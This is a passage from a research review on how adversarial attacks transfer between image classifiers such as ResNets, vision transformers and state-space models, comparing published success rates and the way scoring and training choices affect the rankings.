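Ilyas and colleagues tested the theory by training networks on pictures in which only the brittle features matched the label. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, they ran 100 steps of PGD to make an ordinary ResNet-50 return the next class on the list, so that it classified a cat as a deer, for example. The Euclidean length of the change was at most 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, that is about 2 per value on the 0 to 255 scale. They then labeled each altered picture with its new class and trained a new network on the relabeled pictures.

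Every label in this training set looks wrong to a person. A network that learned from the visible shape of the cat would call an ordinary cat a deer. A network trained on this set can classify ordinary pictures correctly only by using the brittle deer features that the attack added. The new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 64.4%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 5.8% when the attacks came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which relies less on brittle features.

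The test of transfer used five architectures: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. Each had two scores:

- its accuracy on ordinary test pictures after training on the relabelled set, which shows how well it can learn the ResNet-50's brittle features;
- the transfer success rate of attacks from the original ResNet-50 against a normally trained network of the same architecture.

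Architectures with higher accuracy were also easier to fool. Ilyas and colleagues plot the results without printing the values or stating the denominator of the transfer rate. On the chart, the accuracies lie between 25% and 50% and the transfer rates between 60% and 100%, with VGG-16 lowest on both. A second chart shows the same pattern for targeted attacks. The targeted result supports the theory more strongly, because shared features should push both networks towards the same wrong class.

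### What five architectures and one source can show

There are only five data points, and they are not independent. ResNet-50 is the source's own architecture and ResNet-18 belongs to the same family, so attacks should transfer well to both whatever the reason for transfer. Even if the other three models, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and DenseNet, ranked in the same order by accuracy and by transfer, that would happen by chance one time in six.

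Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, points out that the accuracy scores measure how well each architecture captures the features of a ResNet-50 in particular. VGG-16 scored far below the others, but it may have brittle features of its own, which would help explain why attacks transfer so well between VGG networks. Repeating the relabelling test with a VGG source would show whether VGG-16 learns brittle features poorly in general or only those of the ResNet-50.

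In a reply published with Nakano's article, Ilyas and colleagues say that VGG and AlexNet are not much more robust than ResNets overall. They did find that the first few layers of both networks, but not the later ones, were almost as stable under attack as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. VGG and AlexNet may therefore process small changes differently from a ResNet without being much safer against a white-box attack.

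The blog post *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which has the same title as the paper, says that "similarly expressive models" should find and use the same brittle features. A much less expressive network may miss many of them, and attacks that depend on them should then fail. Such a network should also be a poor source, since an attack computed on it can't reverse features that it doesn't use. This fits the results for LeNet, an old, plain network that was both a resistant target and a poor source.

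On ImageNet, Wu, Zhu and colleagues found that deeper members of a network family were harder to fool with attacks from outside the family. This does not fit well with the idea that better learners pick up more of the shared brittle features, which predicts that deeper members should be easier to fool. Deeper networks may gain enough from robust features to offset any extra brittle ones, though nobody has measured this for those networks. The prediction is more plausible for a network that learns much less than the source, such as LeNet, than for differences within a family, such as between ResNet-18 and ResNet-101.

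### Entangled features and the limits of the theory

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many brittle features are small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than accidents of a dataset, such as a faint texture that happens to appear in most pictures of dogs. They describe these features as entangled with the robust ones.

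To test this, they trained a classifier on relabelled pictures like those of Ilyas and colleagues, in which robust features pointed to the wrong label. They then built test pictures in which only robust features were informative. They made each one by adjusting an unrelated picture until it produced the same response as an original test picture in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. If brittle and robust features were unrelated, the classifier should have done no better than guessing on these pictures.

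Scores on nine-class ImageNet ranged from 21.8% to 24.4%, depending on how robust the network used to build the images was, compared with about 11% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, scores ranged from 11.1% to 14.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. The ImageNet result is clear evidence of entanglement, but the CIFAR-10 margin is small.

Entanglement would explain why networks with different designs share weak points. A dog's nose is useful to any network that learns to recognise dogs, whereas an accidental texture might be useful only to some designs. Springer and colleagues also predicted, and found, that adversarially trained networks are better sources than ordinary ones. *Defense That Attacks* reports the same for 36 convolutional and transformer architectures. Both findings support the idea of shared features, but they are about sources, so they don't show which targets lack those features.

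Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how general the brittle features are. They compared supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled pictures, with three methods that don't need labels:

- contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar responses to altered versions of the same picture;
- masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden patches;
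- diffusion, which teaches it to remove noise.

Researchers trained networks with four methods, including supervised learning and diffusion, on pictures that contained only robust or only brittle features. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method achieved with ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for brittle ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, brittle features had a ratio of 0.65 under supervised learning and 0.14 under diffusion. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods.

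Li and colleagues conclude that brittle features are shortcuts tied to a learning method and are not truly useful. Architecture may explain part of the gap, since the supervised network was a ResNet-50 and the diffusion model was a U-Net. The criticism also matters less for comparisons between supervised classifiers, which could all share the same shortcuts. But it suggests that a target could resist attacks from a source with the same architecture because of how the target was trained.

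Shared features may not account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks. A network trained on relabelled versions of these examples did not learn to classify ordinary images. This result fits the theory that shared features cause transfer, but it also means that a network can have weaknesses that no other network shares.

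### A similarity score for 69 ImageNet networks

If attacks transfer because networks share brittle features, they should transfer better between networks with similar designs. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) examined this with 69 ImageNet networks in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*. To limit the influence of clean accuracy, they chose networks that classify 79% to 83% of pictures correctly. They also excluded networks that were trained on extra data, used unusual picture sizes or were trained to copy another network's answers.

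They attacked a sample of 5,000 pictures with 50 steps of PGD, a budget of 8/255 and a learning rate of 0.1. For two networks A and B, their score, Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT), is

SAT(A, B) = log max{ εₛ, 100 · (1 / 2|X|) · Σ ( [A(x_B) ≠ y] + [B(x_A) ≠ y] ) }

X is the set of pictures that both networks classify correctly before the attack, and |X| is the number of pictures in it. The picture x_A is the adversarial version of x computed on A, and x_B is the version computed on B. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it isn't. The sum runs over X, and the small constant εₛ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The score is the logarithm of the average of two transfer success rates, from A to B and from B to A, in percent. If every attack succeeded in both directions, the score would be log 100, or about 4.6.

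The average score over all 69 networks was 2.73, or a success rate of roughly 15%. ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights averaged 4.23, or about 69%, and those trained with different techniques averaged 3.27, or about 26%. Differences in design therefore reduced transfer more than differences in training, although the 69 networks also differed somewhat in their training.

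### Which parts of the design matter

Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components:

- the base architecture (convolutional, transformer, MLP-Mixer, a hybrid, or a design found by automated search), and whether resolution falls in stages through the network;
- the input layer, the input resolution and whether pooling, which shrinks the picture by summarising neighbouring values, follows the input layer;
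- the type of normalisation, the activation function and the pooling before the final answer;
- self-attention between positions in the picture, attention between channels (the outputs of different filters), and where in a block the channel attention sits;
- depthwise convolution and group convolution, two cheaper forms of convolution.

An MLP-Mixer processes patches of the picture as a vision transformer does, but with fully connected layers instead of attention.

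A regression model made of 500 small decision trees predicted the SAT score for each pair of networks from the components that differed between them. Shuffling the data for one component at a time showed how much the predictions depended on it. Base architecture mattered most. The input layer and input resolution mattered about as much as normalisation, activation and attention, while depthwise convolution mattered little.

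This ranking is somewhat uncertain because many components occur together. Most of the transformers in the set split the input image into patches, and they also tend to use the same normalisation and activation function. The regression may therefore attribute one component's effect to another. Changing a single component and retraining the network would be a better test.

Hwang and colleagues also sorted the networks into ten clusters using only their SAT scores:

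| Cluster | Networks | What most of them have in common | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 16×16 input patches, constant resolution | ViT-S, DeiT-B |
| 2 | 8 | 4×4 input patches, falling resolution | Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T |
| 3 | 7 | Transformers with falling resolution | PiT-S, PiT-B |
| 4 | 6 | Convolution with self-attention | HaloNet-50, BoTNet-26 |
| 5 | 6 | Convolution with self-attention and channel attention | SE-BoTNet-33, SE-HaloNet-33 |
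| 6 | 12 | ResNets and close relatives | ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 |
| 7 | 6 | Automated search | EfficientNet-B2, RegNetY-32 |
| 8 | 6 | Stacked 3×3 filters at the input | NFNet-L0, ResNeSt-50 |
| 9 | 7 | Mixed designs, many with ReLU | RegNetX-320, HRNet-W32 |
| 10 | 4 | 7×7 input filters, Leaky ReLU | CSPResNet-50, CSPResNeXt-50 |

Cluster 2 illustrates the role of the input layer. It contains ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, and Swin-T, a transformer, both of which take 4×4 patches as input.

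SAT defines similarity by how well attacks transfer, so its scores can't show that attacks transfer well between similar networks. They do show that network design helps to predict transfer, whereas Klause and Bunzel found that centred kernel alignment did not predict it reliably. But none of the 13 components is depth or parameter count, so the study doesn't test whether small or shallow networks are safer. Its accuracy limits also exclude AlexNet and the VGG networks, weak learners that might resist transferred attacks by failing to learn brittle features.

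### Why the score can't identify the weaker target

Averaging the two directions makes SAT symmetric, as a measure of similarity should be, but hides which network is easier to fool. For DenseNet-121 and VGG-13, Wu, Zhu and colleagues' rates of 58.7% and 15.9% average 37.3%, which gives a score of 3.62, the same as for a pair with 37.3% in both directions.

A low average score across all of a network's partners could mean either that the network resists attacks or that attacks computed on it transfer poorly. The published scores don't determine the success rate in each direction, because the 69 networks form 2,346 pairs, each with one score and two unknown rates.

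Transfer rates in the two directions may differ considerably. Hwang and colleagues tested a version of the score that takes less computation, using only attacks from one network of the pair, and its correlation with the full score was 0.82. This correlation is partly due to the full score already including the one-way rate. If two quantities have equal variance and a correlation of c, each has a correlation of √((1 + c)/2) with their average. Setting this equal to 0.82 gives a c of only about 0.34. This estimate is rough because it ignores the logarithm, but it suggests that the rate in one direction is a poor predictor of the rate in the other.

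Anyone with enough computing power could recreate the one-way data. Hwang and colleagues list each network's name in PyTorch Image Models, a public library, and the attack settings. Attacking 5,000 pictures on each of 69 networks would produce 345,000 adversarial pictures and require about 17 million gradient calculations. Testing each adversarial picture on the other 68 networks would require about 23 million classifications. A different sample of pictures would change the exact rates but probably not the overall pattern.

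The resulting matrix could help separate the effect of a target's size from that of its accuracy, which are confounded in most comparisons of targets. RegNetX-320 has about four times as many parameters as ResNet-50, but both fall within the same four-point range of clean accuracy. The averages would need to give each cluster of sources equal weight, because ResNet-50 would be attacked from 11 other members of its cluster and CSPResNet-50 from only three.

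## Vision transformers and other recent architectures as targets

All 20 networks in Klause and Bunzel's ranking are convolutional, so it leaves out vision transformers. Plain vision transformers are among the hardest networks to fool with attacks computed on convolutional networks, so newer or more elaborate designs are not always easier to fool. However, they lose much of this advantage when the attack is computed on another transformer. Other recent designs, such as ConvNeXt and Swin, are more vulnerable to attacks computed on one another. In one comparison, the older ResNet-50 resisted such attacks better than they did.

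### How a transformer's input gradient differs

The transformer ViT-B/16 cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches, each 16 pixels wide. A patch contains 768 colour values, which the first layer converts into a list of numbers called a token. Each attention layer then computes a new vector for every token from all the tokens:

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ carries the content of token j, and the weight aᵢⱼ sets how much token j contributes to the new vector for token i. Both depend on the picture, so a small change to the picture has two effects:

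dzᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ dvⱼ + Σⱼ vⱼ daᵢⱼ

The first sum is the change in the content of the patches, and the second is the change in how the layer weights them. An ordinary convolutional layer has no equivalent of the second sum, because its filter weights stay fixed after training. A convolutional layer also combines only nearby values, whereas attention can combine values from opposite corners of the image even in the first layer.

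These differences could make a transformer's input gradient point in a different direction from a convolutional network's, which would lower gradient alignment and weaken transferred attacks, but they give no reason to expect smaller gradients. White-box results are consistent with this. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) ran PGD with a budget of about 16/255 directly on three transformers and four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for all seven, so any resistance that transformers show to transferred attacks is not a sign of general robustness.

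### The early finding that attacks pass poorly between the two kinds

Mahmood and colleagues also measured transfer between the seven networks. For each pair, they used 1,000 pictures that both networks classified correctly, tried FGSM, PGD and a version of PGD with momentum, and kept the highest of the three success rates. The results for two ResNets and two transformers that take 224-pixel pictures were as follows:

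| Source | ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 as targets | ViT-B and ViT-L as targets |
|---|---|---|
| The other ResNet, or either ResNet | 87% to 89% | 19% to 26% |
| The other ViT, or either ViT | 40% to 44% | 89% to 91% |

Attacks transferred as well among transformers as among ResNets. Attacks made on transformers fooled ResNets about twice as often as attacks made on ResNets fooled transformers, which could mean that transformers are better sources, more resistant targets, or both.

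Training may also explain part of the gap. The transformers learned from a much larger set of pictures before their ImageNet training, and the ResNets did not. The study included two convolutional networks with similar extra training, from the Big Transfer family. Attacks from ResNet-50 fooled the larger one on 24.4% of pictures, close to ViT-B's 23.8%, but fooled the smaller one on 55.3%. A convolutional network can therefore resist a ResNet's attacks about as well as a transformer does. *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to separate design from training. The team tested printable adversarial patches on four networks with the same ViT-B/16 layout but different pre-training, and success ranged from 40% to almost 100%. However, they appear to have optimised the patches separately for each network, so these results don't measure transfer.

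### Recent results with convolutional sources

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes four transformer targets: ViT, PiT, Swin and Visformer. PiT and Swin reduce the resolution in stages, as most convolutional networks do, and Visformer mixes convolution with attention. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and the reported rates are calculated over all 1,000 adversarial images.

The following table compares a plain attack, iterative FGSM, with a strong one, OPS, which combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the picture. The last column shows Virtual Dense Connection (VDC), an attack computed on the ViT instead of ResNet-50. VDC adds routes for the gradient between the transformer's layers.

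| Target | Iterative FGSM, from ResNet-50 | OPS, from ResNet-50 | VDC, from ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 36.5% | 98.8% | 74.2% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 33.6% | 98.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 17.7% | 98.7% | 59.1% |
| ResNet-50 | – | – | 51.6% |
| Swin | 15.7% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| Visformer | 14.4% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| PiT | 11.7% | 95.3% | 64.0% |
| ViT | 7.5% | 90.6% | – |

Under the plain attack, every transformer had a lower error rate than every convolutional target, though Inception-v3's rate was only two points higher than Swin's. Differences in clean accuracy may explain part of this gap. Architecture matters most against weak attacks, and the differences nearly vanish under OPS. The ViT still classified 9.4% of the pictures correctly under OPS, compared with 1.2% for VGG-16, but both accuracies are too low to be usable.

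Targeted attacks from ResNet-50 produced a different ranking. In one comparison of nine attacks, Visformer returned the attacker's chosen label more often than any other target under seven of them. With an attack called Learn to Transform, the rate was 93.6% for Visformer, 84.3% for Swin, 80.5% for VGG-16 and 41.5% for the ViT, which had the lowest rate of the seven standard targets under all nine attacks. The rates for Visformer and Swin may be high because a targeted attack needs the target to recognise the features of the chosen class, which a more accurate network may do more reliably. Errors that a weak network makes anyway also count for much less in a targeted test, since few of them will match the chosen label.

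Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, tested many more targets. They trained a separate neural network, a generator, to alter pictures so as to disturb one channel in a middle layer of VGG-16. The changes were at most 10 out of 255, and the test used 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The success rate is the share of pictures whose predicted label changed, whether or not the first prediction was correct. With one adversarial version of each picture, the results for 41 targets were:

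| Group | Targets | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 16 | 84.0% | AlexNet, 49.8% | DLA, 97.9% |
| Transformer | 7 | 25.0% | ViT-B, 18.0% | DaViT, 31.6% |
| Hybrid or efficient | 18 | 53.6% | CrossViT, 19.2% | MobileViT, 92.1% |

Every transformer resisted the attack better than every network in the convolutional group. The attack may have been better suited to convolutional targets, because Nakka and Alahi chose which channels to attack by testing the generators on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. Choosing them with VGG-16 or ResNet-152 made little difference, but those networks are convolutional too.

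Among the convolutional networks, the results give mixed support to the claim that simple networks resist better. AlexNet was the hardest to fool, but the much smaller and similarly accurate SqueezeNet changed its label on 89.5% of pictures. AlexNet's advantage also depended on the attack. Under each of four older generator attacks from the same source, at least one more modern convolutional network was fooled less often. The earliest of these attacks, for example, fooled AlexNet on 50.7% of pictures and a version of ResNet-50 without normalisation layers on 34.5%. The transformers, which are far more recent than AlexNet and usually larger than SqueezeNet, resisted better than both.

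### What happens when the source is a transformer

Most transfer studies compute their attacks on a ResNet or a VGG network, which may make transformers look safer than they are. The benchmark's results for ViT sources support this suspicion. Wang and colleagues tested nine attacks computed on the ViT, and ResNet-50 was the hardest of the other standard targets to fool under seven of them, ahead of PiT, Visformer and Swin. Whether ResNet-50 is harder to fool than the newer transformers therefore depends on which kind of network the attacker uses. VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 remained easy to fool, so the result doesn't extend to older convolutional networks in general.

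In an earlier study, *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2023) seemed to find a transformer advantage with mixed sources. They took six networks pre-trained on ImageNet, gave each a new final layer for three smaller datasets, and attacked each with PGD at 4/255, using only pictures that all six classified correctly. They scored each target's vulnerability by combining the success rates from the other five sources, then put the scores on a common scale. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the ViT scored 0.30, three designs they call hybrids averaged 0.60, and two ResNets averaged 0.96.

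The mix of source models favours the ViT in this comparison. Each ResNet was tested against attacks made with another ResNet, but no attack on the ViT came from another network in its own group. The most similar source was DeiT, a transformer trained partly to match a convolutional network's predictions.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) gives a matrix of transfer results for 16 networks from six designs, attacked with FGSM at 8/255. The matrix helps separate a target's own resistance from the effect of having similar networks among the sources. Attacks from the small ViT caused errors on 45.2% of images in the base-size ViT but only 18.3% in ResNet-50. Attacks from ResNet-50 caused errors on 10.9% in the base-size ViT. A transformer is thus much more vulnerable than ResNet-50 to attacks from another transformer, but more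 resistant than most networks to attacks from a ResNet.

The comparison is fairer when the source model resembles neither target. VMamba uses neither a ResNet's blocks nor a ViT's attention, and attacks from its base-size version produced error rates of 13.8% in the ViT and 18.8% in ResNet-50. With Swin as the source, the rates were 12.4% and 13.4%. About one point of each gap probably comes from ResNet-50's higher error rate on unaltered images. The ViT may therefore have some advantage of its own, but it is far smaller than its advantage under attacks from older convolutional networks.

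### High transfer rates between medical classifiers

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that transformers are more vulnerable to transferred attacks than convolutional networks. They tested four convolutional networks and three transformers on tissue slides, skin lesions, eye images and chest X-rays, using seven attacks and perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The mean success rate for each source-target pair ranged from 91.1% to 93.4% between different transformers and from 72.0% to 82.4% between different convolutional networks.

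The source and target always came from the same group. The study didn't test attacks from a ResNet on a ViT, or the reverse, so its results don't contradict the low transfer rates that other studies found between the two. At most, the results would mean that an attacker with one transformer has a good chance of fooling another, as Mahmood and colleagues had already found on ImageNet.

The rates also may not measure the attacks' effect. Curl and colleagues used networks with ImageNet weights and didn't train them further on the medical pictures. ImageNet's labels are everyday objects and animals, so such networks would have no outputs for tissue types or retinal diseases. If the networks had new, untrained final layers, their predictions would be close to random. Random guesses among the nine tissue classes, seven skin classes and five eye classes would be wrong about 89%, 86% and 80% of the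 time. Curl and colleagues counted every input misclassified after the attack as a success and gave no accuracy for unaltered pictures.

The effect of the budget also suggests that most of the errors were present before the attack. When the budget rose sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, the success rate between transformers stayed between 91.4% and 92.8%, and the rate between convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%. If the attacks were causing most of the errors, the larger budget should have done much more damage.

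Most of the gap between the groups comes from one dataset. On chest X-rays, where a picture can have several correct labels, the transferred rate was 100% for transformers and 52.8% for convolutional networks. Since the four datasets count equally, this 47-point difference contributes about 12 points of the overall gap of roughly 15. By the same rough calculation, the groups differ by about four points on average across the other three datasets. The study is therefore weak evidence that transformers are more exposed, and it doesn't show that simpler medical classifiers would be safer.

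### Modern convolutional designs and state-space models

Recent networks without self-attention help show whether the resistance of transformers comes from attention or from something newer networks share. ConvNeXt is convolutional but borrows several features from transformers. Nakka and Alahi put it in their hybrid group with three other designs that rely on convolution: ConvMixer, EfficientNet and RDNet. Attacks from VGG-16 changed the labels of 70.9% of pictures in ConvNeXt, 76.1% in ConvMixer, 60.6% in EfficientNet and 50.7% in RDNet. The average of 65% is below the convolutional group's 84% but far above the transformers' 25%. Newer design and training may help a convolutional network against an old source, but they don't make it nearly as resistant as a plain transformer.

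State-space models read the patches as a sequence and carry information from one patch to the next. In their basic form, each step is

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ  and  yₜ = C hₜ

where xₜ is the current input, hₜ a running summary of the sequence so far and yₜ the output. The matrices A, B and C come from training, and in newer versions some of them also vary with the input. VMamba scans the picture in four directions, so that information can reach each patch from all sides. MambaVision combines a state-space model with attention.

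The next table shows error rates under attack for the base-size networks in the matrix by Malik and colleagues, with ResNet-50 for comparison. The rates are calculated from the accuracies they report. Without an attack, these networks misclassified 2% to 3.3% of what appears to be the same set of 5,000 pictures.

| Source | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | ViT | Swin | VMamba | MambaVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
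| ResNet-50 | – | 16.6% | 10.9% | 14.6% | 16.2% | 15.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 18.3% | – | 13.8% | 29.2% | 30.2% | 25.2% |
| ViT | 18.1% | 16.4% | – | 21.5% | 15.5% | 17.5% |
| Swin | 13.4% | 22.7% | 12.4% | – | 21.0% | 19.0% |
| VMamba | 18.8% | 27.7% | 13.8% | 26.1% | – | 26.9% |
| MambaVision | 16.5% | 20.1% | 11.9% | 19.7% | 23.0% | – |
| Mean over other sources | 17.0% | 20.7% | 12.5% | 22.2% | 21.2% | 20.7% |

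ResNet-50 had a lower mean error rate than four of the five newer designs. Its advantage comes entirely from attacks computed on ConvNeXt, Swin, VMamba and MambaVision, which transferred well among those four networks. The four combine information across the image differently, but all reduce the resolution in stages. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) also found that attacks from Swin fooled VMamba more than attacks from other transformers did, and attributed this to the hierarchical structure that Swin and VMamba share. Hwang and colleagues' clusters similarly put a Swin and a ConvNeXt network together.

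This is some support for an older and smaller network over recent ones. But the other sources include no second ResNet and no VGG network, so ResNet-50 faced attacks from no close relative, while each of the four newer designs faced attacks from three. An attacker with ResNet-152 might reverse the ranking. The ViT has the lowest mean of all, yet it is as recent as most of the others and has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, so the table doesn't support a general preference for small networks. FGSM is also a weak attack, though Malik and colleagues report similar trends in transfer with PGD.

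Larger edits to the picture give less consistent results. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) compared attacks that aren't limited to a small change in each pixel. One of them, DiffAttack, edits the picture through an image-generating diffusion model. When computed on Swin, it fooled ConvNeXt on 67.2% of pictures, MambaVision on 65.5% and ResNet-50 on 54.1%. When computed on Vision Mamba, which is a state-space model like MambaVision, it fooled each of the three targets on between 49.7% and 52.7% of pictures. An attack that recolours the picture, also computed on Swin, instead fooled ResNet-50 most often, at 45.7%, compared with 28.1% for ConvNeXt and 21.1% for MambaVision. Newer networks may tolerate unusual colours better than older ones and still share other weaknesses with Swin.

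### Small and large versions of the same design

Comparing different sizes of the same design is a more direct test of the effect of parameter count. Malik and colleagues included tiny, small and base-size versions of all five newer designs. The table below shows how many percentage points of accuracy each version lost to FGSM attacks generated on ResNet-50. The loss is accuracy on unaltered pictures minus accuracy under attack, assuming both were measured on the same 5,000 pictures.

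| Target | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 16.9 | 15.6 | 14.5 |
| ViT | 16.4 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Swin | 16.6 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| VMamba | 16.0 | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| MambaVision | 16.3 | 15.3 | 12.7 |

The larger version lost less in every case. At the tiny size, all five designs lost almost the same amount, so the ViT's greater resistance to attacks transferred from ResNet-50 appears only at the larger size. Size may not be the only cause, because the base-size ViT was also pretrained on a larger image dataset before its ImageNet training. Malik and colleagues suggest this pretraining as a reason for its strong results on other kinds of distorted images.

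The pattern mostly holds for other sources. In the full matrix, each of the five designs faces 13 sources from outside its own family, and the base-size version had a lower error rate than the tiny one in 54 of the 65 comparisons. Seven of the 11 exceptions involved a base-size source, three a small one and one a tiny one. For instance, attacks from the tiny and small ConvNeXt caused more errors in the tiny MambaVision than in the base-size one, but attacks from the base-size ConvNeXt caused fewer. A large target may therefore resist attacks partly because it differs from the smaller networks that attackers use, and an attacker with a larger source can remove some of that protection.

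Beyond a certain size, the benefit may also level off. In tests by Mahmood and colleagues, attacks from ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B on 23.8% of images and the deeper ViT-L on 18.8%. Nakka and Alahi used VGG-16 as the source and found rates of 18.0% and 18.1%, with ViT-L slightly less accurate than ViT-B on unaltered images. The smaller version had no consistent advantage in these comparisons. If "simple" means small, the results within these designs mostly go against the claim.

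## How training, the choice of sources and the scoring rule change the ranking

Two networks with the same architecture can rank far apart as targets. In one comparison of 48 ImageNet networks, ordinary ResNets were fairly easy to fool, while a ResNet-50 trained differently was the hardest. The ranking also depends on which source networks the attacker uses, how researchers score an attack and whether they resize the images. Researchers have to rule out these influences before they can attribute a difference between two targets to their architectures.

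### Separating transfer from general fragility

The comparison of 48 networks comes from Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* They object that a success rate doesn't separate how fragile the target is from how much the source reveals about it. Attacks built on a source that is hard to fool make large changes to the input, and large changes will fool almost any weak target, whatever their direction.

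Their score is based on distortion, which is the Euclidean length of the change divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. The transferred attack supplies only a direction, and they find the smallest step in that direction that fools the target. They then compare this distortion with those of two other attacks on the same target. A white-box attack needs very little distortion. A query attack, which learns only from the target's answers, needs much more. The score is the share of the gap between these two that the transferred attack closes:

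T = (D_query − D_transfer) / (D_query − D_white)

Each D is an average over the same pictures. A score of 1 means that the transferred attack is as efficient as the white-box attack, and 0 means that it is no better than the query attack. Three invented targets show how the score differs from a success rate:

| Target | D_white | D_query | D_transfer | Score | Fooled within a budget of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
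| A | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.75 | yes |
| B | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.75 | no |
| C | 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 | −0.25 | yes |

B needs twice as much distortion as A under every attack, so it looks safer at a fixed distortion budget. A and B have equal scores because the source's direction is equally useful against both. C has the lowest score but is easy to fool, because any attack on it needs little distortion. A low score therefore means that the source is a poor guide to attacking the target, but the target may still be easy to fool.

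Maho and colleagues used 100 pictures that all 48 networks classified correctly, which avoids the problem of unequal clean accuracy. They tested three attacks designed to transfer and allowed the query attacks 2,000 queries per picture. With sources chosen at random from outside the target's family, the three transfer attacks had average scores of −0.16, −0.12 and −0.72. Choosing the best source for each picture raised the averages to 0.52, 0.46 and 0.34.

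A few very difficult pictures can pull such an average down. Suppose the transferred attack on A needed a distortion of 2 on nine pictures and 50 on a tenth. The mean would be 6.8 and the score −0.45, even though the attack did well on the other nine. Distortions that large did occur, as on one published picture of a tram, where the best source needed 6.94 and the worst 128.7. But outliers don't fully explain low averages, because against one target, a small CoaT-Lite transformer, a randomly chosen source had almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the query attack.

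The hardest target was the specially trained ResNet-50, although ResNets as a family were fairly easy targets. Next came a lightweight PiT, then ConViT-tiny, a small transformer whose attention layers start out behaving like convolutions. Both have few parameters, which might explain their rank, but they are also recent designs, more intricate than a ResNet. They may also resemble target C, which combined a low score with little resistance at a fixed budget. These scores therefore don't contradict Malik and colleagues' finding that larger versions of a design usually lost less accuracy than smaller ones.

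The ResNet-50 is a bigger problem for any claim for or against simple networks. It has the same layers and parameter count as an ordinary ResNet-50, so neither can explain why it ranked so far from related networks. Because the score discounts the target's general robustness, the ranking suggests that directions computed on other networks were a poor guide to this network's weak points.

### One architecture with two kinds of training

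That ResNet-50 had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against itself. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on unaltered pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the worst change within a budget:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

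At each step of adversarial training, an attack such as PGD approximates the worst change δ to a picture, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on unaltered pictures.

*Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, compared standard and adversarial training in the same architectures. Its transfer test used four small source architectures (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNet-v2 and ViT-Tiny) and eight larger target architectures. Each architecture had a standard version with weights from TensorFlow and a version that the team adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255. The attack followed gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the picture, with a budget of 16/255.

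The next table gives accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images, averaged over the four sources of each kind. Each cell lists the standard target's accuracy first and the adversarially trained target's second.

| Target | No attack | Standard sources | Adversarially trained sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 | 74.8% / 64.1% | 21.2% / 46.4% | 16.0% / 12.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 72.8% / 61.1% | 24.3% / 47.3% | 14.5% / 11.9% |
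| ResNet-RS-152 | 80.6% / 67.5% | 35.4% / 51.4% | 28.5% / 14.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 76.2% / 68.1% | 30.0% / 47.8% | 30.4% / 14.6% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 84.4% / 66.5% | 51.5% / 48.7% | 47.1% / 14.0% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 73.1% / 57.2% | 17.9% / 42.4% | 11.7% / 9.3% |
| NASNet-Large | 80.6% / 62.2% | 35.0% / 47.4% | 28.6% / 12.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 83.8% / 68.2% | 47.8% / 53.2% | 35.9% / 16.2% |
| Mean | 78.3% / 64.3% | 32.9% / 48.1% | 26.6% / 13.2% |

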